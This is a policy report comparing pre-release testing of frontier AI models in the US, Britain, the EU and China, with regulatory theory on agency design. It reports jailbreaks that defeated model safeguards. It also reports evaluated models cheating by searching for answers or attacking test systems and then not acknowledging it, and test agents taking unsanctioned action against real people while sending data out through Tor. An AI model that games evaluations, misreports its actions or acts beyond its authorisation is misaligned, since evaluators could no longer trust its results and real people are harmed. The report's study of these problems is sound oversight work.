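# Who should test AI models before release: single-purpose bodies or broad regulators

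## What testing before release involves and what makes a tester credible

Pre-deployment testing means that someone other than the developer examines an AI model before its release. Testers mostly examine frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because nobody has yet seen what these do when the public uses them. British government testers began this work around the start of 2024, and governments still disagree about who should do it.

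A government could have a new AI model tested before release by a small organisation whose only job is testing AI models, or by a regulator that already oversees other industries. It could also divide the work, with an intelligence agency testing the model's hacking abilities and a defence laboratory testing its knowledge of biology. The United States uses CAISI, an AI testing centre in its Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a testing and research body inside a government department. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, while China relies on its internet regulator. By May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major US frontier developer had agreed to show CAISI its models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40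 assessments. Participation was voluntary, as is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House finalised that August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The steps of a test

Before testing a model, testers have to negotiate access with its developer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what they want. This includes the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers also want to switch the developer's filters on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and talk regularly with the engineers who know it best. They would also like a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests, since a developer that keeps the questions could train its next model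 on them, even by accident. CAISI gets at least some of this access. Developers give it versions with weaker guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Next the testers choose which dangers to look for, because no one can test a general-purpose model for everything. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour matters because it could lead to loss of control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses that term for both people's inability to monitor or correct a system and a system's active resistance to their oversight.

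A named danger is still too vague to test, so UK AISI writes down a path from an ability to a harm and builds tests for points along it. If the worry is a beginner with bad intentions, the test prompts should read like a beginner's, perhaps copied from recordings of real beginners. If the harm is too dangerous to try, testers need a harmless stand-in and evidence that it predicts the real thing. Ideally, testers also decide in advance which scores would count as alarming, though in 2024 UK AISI said it was still working towards this. It was already writing the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before the model arrived, which leaves less room to fit the claims to the results.

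Then the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called capability elicitation. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what a better prompt would get, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members. So testers rewrite prompts, fine-tune the model, get round its refusals, and put it inside "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools, manage files and make repeated attempts. They tune these methods on separate tasks from the ones they score, because otherwise they would overestimate the model. Testers who stop early tend to make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheaper tests, which use less computing power, can understate a model's cyber risk, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget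 tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

To manage the cost of testing, UK AISI initially planned to start with automated questions and tasks. If a result was surprising, people would then probe the model by hand. A worrying result could lead to full expert red-teaming (specialists attacking the model as an adversary would) and to studies of how much better people do a task with the model than with an internet search. UK AISI acknowledged that nobody knew how often the automated tests miss something that the tests by people would catch.

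Elicitation also has hazards. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI ran cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' filters. UK AISI reported that on 28 July its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

After measuring what the model can do, testers turn its filters back on and try to get past them. A model that could help build a weapon may still be tolerable if no user can get that help from it. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises results up to late 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks (attacks that defeat the safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests) in every system it had tested. Safeguard results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing*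 describes how relaxing a filter threshold or adding one new tool can change the risk even when the model itself stays the same.

Judging means deciding from a model's test scores how dangerous it is. UK AISI compares the model with other leading models and with people, either experts or non-experts depending on the risk. These comparisons can show that a model is better than the last one, but there is no agreed way to decide from them whether it is too dangerous to release. The International Network's guide excludes both the interpretation of results and safeguard tests from its scope. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

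Finally, the testers report their results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to share enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Different readers need different reports, because the developer needs the details of each weakness to fix it, but publishing those details would show others how to exploit it.

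### How much of the model the tester sees

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model into three depths. (The weights are the numbers, set in training, that make up the model.)

| Access | What the tester can do | What it is good for | Risk to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Finds dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, but results depend heavily on the prompts tried | Low |
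| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and fine-tune on custom data | Better estimates of the upper limit of ability | Outsiders may work out the model's size and design |
| White-box | See and change the internal states in full, and fine-tune towards any objective | Can uncover abilities and behaviours that prompting misses entirely | Outsiders may reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

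Black-box access in this sense may include the helpful-only version and a switch for the filters, but at the end of 2025 most outside testers had only the access an ordinary user has, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The fine-tuning access UK AISI has requested would count as grey-box. Developers can give deeper access without handing over the weights by letting testers work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection to its servers.

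Access labels such as "grey-box" are unreliable in a contract. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean having a deployed model's logs, prompts and tool records but none of its internals. An agency that asks for "grey-box access" could get the wrong thing, and would do better to list the items it wants.

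### Setting the standard, testing, judging, enforcing

The question of who should test AI models covers four jobs. The first is setting the standard, for instance how much help with a weapon is too much. The second is running the test, and the third is judging whether the result breaches the standard. The fourth is enforcing the decision. The strongest form of enforcement is approval power, the legal authority to stop a release until the agency is satisfied.

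Other industries combine these jobs in very different ways. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. They divided an audit into three stages, developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, with enforcement as a further step. For civil aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors. For new drugs, the firm has to supply the evidence and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes something similar for frontier models, calls this approval regulation. None of this shows which split works best, since Stein and colleagues recorded who does what and did not measure how well it went. A radio transmitter is also easier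 to test than a frontier model, because its limits are numbers that anyone with the right instrument can check.

In AI, the four jobs are split among different organisations. Developers write many of the standards themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, and every policy in the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds. UK AISI runs tests and interprets the results, but it is not a regulator and does not intend its findings to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", as techUK (2024), a trade association, explained to its members. A government could give testing to a specialist body and leave enforcement to a regulator with wide powers. An argument for moving one job has little bearing on who should do the other three.

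### From single-purpose to broad

A single-purpose body's only or main job is testing AI models, while a broad regulator has several mandates or oversees several industries. These are the ends of a scale, and few organisations are exactly at either end. The FDA is well towards the broad end. According to *Certified Safe*, it regulates products that make up 20 percent of US consumer spending. UK AISI is near the single-purpose end, but its index of posts for 2025 and 2026 includes a study of workplace productivity, another of what chatbots tell voters, and grants to 60 projects on AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). A testing team inside a large regulator would be hard to place, because it has one job but belongs to an organisation with many.

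People who favour a single-purpose body often have one of three properties in mind: small size, a narrow mandate with few competing goals, or legal independence, which makes it hard for a minister to overrule the body or close it down. A body can have one of these without the others. CAISI's core work covers a short list of national security risks, but it operates inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and, as Tom's Hardware noted, had no permanent legal standing in May 2026. UK AISI also has a fairly narrow mandate, but in 2024 it described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Evidence that small bodies move faster therefore doesn't show that a body with one job will stand up to a minister.

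### What makes findings credible

A testing body is credible to the extent that others have reason to believe its findings and to expect that they will matter. This depends mostly on whether the body can find what is there, whether it will report what it finds, and whether its findings have consequences.

Measuring what a model can do depends on access and elicitation, and increasingly on whether the model got its score without cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time. Cheating meant acting outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that runs the test. (UK AISI uses the word without assuming an intent to deceive.) Asking the model afterwards does not solve the problem, because models did not consistently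 acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand and run an automated monitor. They know of no successful cheating in their published results, but they could have missed some. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, whereas a small testing budget makes it look less capable.

Outsiders find it harder to judge whether a body will report its findings, because some secrecy is justified. UK AISI wrote in November 2024 that it could not publish all its results, which often contain sensitive material, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming. Outsiders cannot directly tell whether a finding was withheld for security or because it was awkward. *Frontier AI Auditing* records that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Under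 a voluntary scheme, a tester that embarrasses a developer may not see that developer's next model, which gives testers a reason to withhold awkward findings.

Test findings can lead to action even without legal power behind them. A developer may repair a safeguard after seeing the attack that beat it, and a government may decide to step in. But under a purely voluntary arrangement, the developer can also ignore the findings and release the model on schedule. An agency with the power to approve releases but only black-box access has a different weakness, because it makes binding decisions on limited evidence.

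### Two ways to be wrong

Officials who act on test results can clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Charnock and colleagues describe corresponding errors in the tests themselves. A false negative misses a model's abilities, and a false positive overestimates them. They argue that wider access and more time reduce both. Even when the measurement is right, officials can make the wrong decision if they apply a bad standard.

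Officials can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm, but they will then delay more safe ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 models are tested in a year and 2 are dangerous. A test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones lets through an average of 0.4 dangerous models a year and delays 1.8 safe ones. If officials lower the threshold so that the test catches 95 percent of the dangerous models but flags 30 percent of the safe ones, it lets through 0.1 dangerous models and delays 5.4 safe ones. Officials would need a better test to reduce the misses to 0.1 without delaying more safe models.

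The public mostly notices dangerous products that reach the market. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and over 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962 and required trials of effectiveness.

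A good drug delayed in a queue seldom makes the news, because the patients it would have helped rarely know about it. AIDS patients in the 1980s were one exception; they knew what they were waiting for, and protested. The company always knows about the delay, and can count the lost months of sales, name the rival that got ahead, and explain this to the agency or the minister. Industry therefore presses steadily against delay, while the public tends to press for caution only after a disaster.

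AI may not follow the pattern closely. The 1937 deaths were traced to a particular drug, but a company whose network has been hacked may never learn which model helped the intruder. The FDA could also send inspectors to collect the remaining 234 gallons of the drug, but nobody can collect the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. And if an agency holds back a model, the developer might still use it internally, which *Certified Safe* lists among the ways firms could evade an approval scheme.

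## The bodies that test models now and what their findings can trigger

The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all have arrangements for examining AI models, but a bad test result would have different consequences in each. In China, the internet regulator can keep a service from launching. The European Commission can order a model off the market, although its powers mostly take effect after release. British and American testers can report their findings to the developer and other officials, but must rely on them to act. In June 2026, however, the US government used export law to restrict two models three days after launch, and the developer switched both off worldwide.

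### CAISI's voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign testing agreements with CAISI, in August 2024. Their agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. CAISI said it had also renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website that month without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

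CAISI tests models with weakened safeguards and can also work in classified environments, which matters when the test questions are secret. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A developer can therefore deal with one office while experts from several agencies examine its model.

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations but has not said how many took place before a model's release. Its agreements cover pre-deployment testing, testing after release and other research. CAISI did say that some of the evaluations involved advanced models that were still unreleased in May.

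When CAISI finds a weakness, it usually tells the developer, which may then fix it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how this worked for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. The institutes found vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen the classifiers. This is the developer's own account, though, and developers have little reason to write about findings they ignored.

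No law requires the rest of the federal government to listen to CAISI either. By November 2026 it had been renamed, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic itself decided that the model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the White House had been considering government vetting since at least the spring, and an early draft of its executive order would have made vetting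 mandatory.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is voluntary. Its full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Who has to be consulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, set the threshold, and design a framework for developers | The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST) |
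| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War |
| Choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early | The developer and the federal government together | Nobody named |

The order does not mention CAISI. It lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, among those consulted about the benchmark, but does not list the Commerce Department for decisions on particular models. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that the omission was deliberate and that some officials had pushed to put AI security under the traditional security agencies.

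A participating developer would first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If the NSA director decides it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model. The developer and officials then agree on the partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything similar.

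The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Designation by itself does not oblige the developer to do anything. Section 3 closes by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA director cannot use the order to appeal.

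The Congressional Research Service points to some ways a dangerous model could go undetected. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define "covered" too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. This is a serious weakness because the threshold is secret, and even the developer may be unable to tell whether the NSA applied it correctly. It would matter less if designation only led to an invitation to share the model, but the events of June 2026 suggest that designation may have greater consequences.

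Stanciuc reported that officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but had no plans to publish it, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The article also cites a Politico report that the framework covers only the top models from US developers. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

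People disagree about how much this secrecy matters. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the tests may need to be secret but argues that the thresholds do not. She points out that for decades export rules listed the encryption strengths and computer speeds that required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Semafor's columnist argues, in effect, that there is little to hide so far, because nobody can certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He may well be right about the framework's purpose, but the government could still tell companies which models it wants to see, and De Mooy is asking for little more than that on this point.

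### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

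Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two powers in export law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not rely on Executive Order 14409.

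Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers both uses novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers think it lacks that power now. The firm also knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter. If the customer wins, the US government will lose the only legal tool it used in 2026 to restrict a frontier model.

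The finding that led to this came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks of that kind.

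Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify the response. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On Anthropic's account, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from this jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic itself had decided the version without safeguards was too risky for the public, and argued that if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, a government could reasonably act on that risk.

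Anthropic was talking about what one jailbreak had unlocked, and the Center for AI Safety about what others might unlock, so both can be right. Outsiders cannot tell which the government had in mind. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not made the letter public.

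Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. By then Lutnick was speaking of approval, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

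CAISI seems to have had little to do with the decision to act. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities and that his office appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but that these tests had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

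According to Anthropic, CAISI played a larger part in getting the model back. It says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is consistent with Transformer's story, because the tests could have helped officials justify lifting the controls even if the tests played no part in imposing them. It is also awkward for the government, because if CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its technical view gave little support to the letter of 12 June. But CAISI has not published its assessment, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting the favourable part.

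The decision on GPT-5.6 came before the model's public release. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. It said that, at the government's request, it would start with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Transformer describes CAISI's involvement in this case, too, as peripheral.

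The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank strongly opposes this administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its case depends on what would have happened to a developer that refused, and no developer is known to have done so. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. With one model withdrawn and one delayed, it is hard to say whether the government was starting a licensing system or improvising.

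In 2026, American test results had no fixed consequence. A finding could have no effect, or it could reach a few senior officials who then pulled a product from users worldwide. A developer preparing a launch could not predict which would happen.

### UK AISI

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute requires developers to show it their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several large developers agreed to government testing, and UK AISI has since negotiated its access with each of them. It is not a regulator, so it can't delay a release or fine a developer that refuses to cooperate.

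Even so, UK AISI's findings appear in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities, risks and tests that developers usually publish at release. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Transformer attributes the difference partly to UK AISI's budget and staff, which are several times the size of CAISI's.

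The system cards are good evidence that UK AISI had early access and found real weaknesses, and that the developers took them seriously enough to publish them. They are weaker evidence about CAISI. It may have found less, but some of its tests are classified, and the administration had told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. A developer might well leave out findings that CAISI itself was not publishing. The cards also don't show how often UK AISI's findings have changed a release date rather than a filter.

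UK AISI's results also reach other parts of government. It contributes to the work of British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence services that helps organisations defend their networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a worrying result could reach a minister quickly. It is less clear what the minister could do, since Britain has no law for holding back a frontier model. Ministers would have to persuade the developer or, as the Americans did, look for a power in an older law.

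The Fable episode also showed that a tester has little say when another government intervenes. UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch. When Anthropic complied with the American letter, British users lost access to the model along with everyone else, regardless of what UK AISI had concluded.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has the clearest legal powers of the Western bodies. It is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy and also promotes the use of AI in European industry. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers have to evaluate the models themselves,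 reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can go through several stages:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself. It may do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
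3. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply or to reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is itself a ground for a fine.

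Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, the AI Office can use these powers to get further access to a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. It can also insist on deeper access than most outside testers get, although Article 92 does not specify a helpful-only version or fine-tuning, for example, and a developer could dispute what access is appropriate.

But the Act does not make developers wait for approval. They run their own tests before release, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The Office has no reserved period for testing a model before release, and it does not appear to have tested any model that early.

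That could change. A developer might offer early access to avoid a later dispute, and the Commission has been hiring contractors to help it build evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the autumn of 2026 its enforcement powers were only a few months old, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how it will use them. The Act already lists the possible consequences, including who can order a withdrawal and how large the fine can be, whereas a developer in the United States had no such list in June 2026.

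### China's filing system

China's is the only one of these arrangements that requires a public AI service to get clearance before launch. It is run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a broad regulator that also oversees online content, personal data protection and network security. With six other agencies, the CAC issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice this covers nearly every chatbot open to the Chinese public. The Measures exempt research and internal use, so a company can build and run a powerful model without filing as long as it doesn't offer it to the public in China.

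In China, the developer does most of the testing or hires someone to do it. TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets out how, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

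Two further tests measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should. The second sample includes questions on politically delicate subjects, such as China's history and political system, so that a developer can't pass by having the model avoid them. The Chinese regulator has published both limits, whereas the American cyber threshold is secret.

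The developer then sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with accounts officials can use to try the model. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes lists of services that have filed successfully. Companies that only build an app on a model already filed can use a simpler local registration.

The Measures set no deadline for the decision. In July 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that one company in Hangzhou failed on its first attempt for reasons it found unclear, asked other companies what to change, and passed on its second. The process took months. The CAC cleared the first group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, though officials had probably been looking at them for some time already.

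The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Many of these are narrow products for a particular company or industry, so the total is not comparable with CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations of mostly advanced models. The CAC doesn't publish how many applicants failed or gave up, so the pass rate is unknown.

A service that fails its assessment cannot lawfully open to the public, and regulators can order corrections to a running service or suspend it. China's system shows that a government can require checks before launch for hundreds of AI services without stopping companies from launching them. It is much weaker evidence about testing for dangerous abilities, because its tests mostly check whether the model says forbidden things, which a developer can do by reading a sample of answers. None of the 31 risks requires the developer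 to measure how well the model hacks or how much it would help a beginner make a weapon. Those tests need specialists and long elicitation.

### The four arrangements side by side

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body | CAISI; the NSA and other security agencies for cyber tests | UK AISI | AI Office | Cyberspace Administration |
| Place in government | Commerce Department; defence and security agencies | Science and technology department | European Commission | National internet regulator with provincial offices |
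| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements; Executive Order 14409, also voluntary | Voluntary agreements | EU AI Act | Interim Measures of 2023 |
| Access | Negotiated, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Negotiated with each developer | Can be compelled, including source code | Developer's own assessment, plus test accounts |
| What is tested | National security risks; hacking abilities under the order | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Compliance and systemic risks | Mostly content and refusals |
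| Before release? | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees | No known case | Yes, required for public services |
| What a finding can trigger | Voluntary fixes; in 2026, export controls and a delay at the White House's discretion | Voluntary fixes; advice to ministers and regulators | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall; fines | Refusal of the filing; suspension |

The four arrangements differ in almost everything, including the political system around them, so we can't tell from the columns which arrangement is best or which feature produced which result. If UK AISI's findings appear more often in system cards, the cause could be its larger budget, its freedom to publish, its closeness to the prime minister's office, or the US administration pushing its own testers aside.

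Nobody knows how many dangerous models any of these bodies has missed. To find out, someone would need to test the same models again with more time and better access, and compare the results. The closest example is the Fable case, in which several testers examined one set of safeguards and Amazon's researchers later found a way round them, but people disagree about whether what Amazon found was dangerous. Much of the American evidence also comes from developers with an interest in defending their products, or from officials speaking anonymously to journalists.

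The cases help least with the choice between a single-purpose body and a broad regulator. UK AISI and CAISI, the two bodies with the longest record of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, are close to single-purpose, and neither has the power to approve releases. The Chinese regulator is broad and has that power, but it mostly tests for other things. No government has yet given either kind of body both the job of testing for dangerous abilities before release and the power to stop a launch.

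## Deciding how many jobs the body should have

Today's AI testers have not existed long enough to show whether a testing body does better with one job or with several. Economists and political scientists have studied the question in other agencies for decades. Much of their theory favours a single job, mainly because officials with several tend to neglect the ones that nobody can measure. There is an important exception for jobs that draw on the same knowledge.

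A job here is a goal the government holds an agency to, such as finding dangerous models or helping the AI industry grow. An agency may perform dozens of tasks for one goal, and a task can serve two goals.

### Effort moves to what superiors can measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how to pay someone who has several tasks. An official might, for example, divide her time between answering developers' questions and searching models for dangerous abilities. Her superior can count the answers but cannot easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a lazy one.

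In the simplest version of the model, an hour of either task is equally tiring, so the official does whichever pays more and stops searching if answers pay even slightly better. The superior could raise the reward for searching to match, but he measures searches so badly that her pay would then depend largely on luck. It is better for him to weaken both rewards. If he can't measure searches at all, the best contract may be a flat salary, as long as the official is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the output well.

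The model also implies that work should be divided so that each worker's tasks have performance measures of similar quality, as *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) summarises it. Targets for the people who answer questions would then not draw anyone away from the searches.

This argument depends on the two tasks competing for the official's time. If answering questions taught her where to search, rewarding answers would improve the searches too. Few governments pay officials by results, but promotions, budgets and a minister's attention can have much the same effect as a bonus. Adding more measures helps to some extent. According to IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, employees respond to additional performance metrics but can struggle to understand complicated pay schemes.

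Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the argument to federal agencies. His central claim, which Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) reported, is that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Few people can see whether the agency has achieved the first goal, so success brings it little reward. The US Forest Service, for example, has to protect wildlife and produce timber. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation on regulators with several goals, describes how the service put timber first and reinforced that choice through its hiring, training and internal oversight. A clear priority helped forest rangers, who work far apart, make consistent decisions, but it also meant giving less weight to wildlife, which Congress had asked the service to protect.

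### How extra missions can weaken effort

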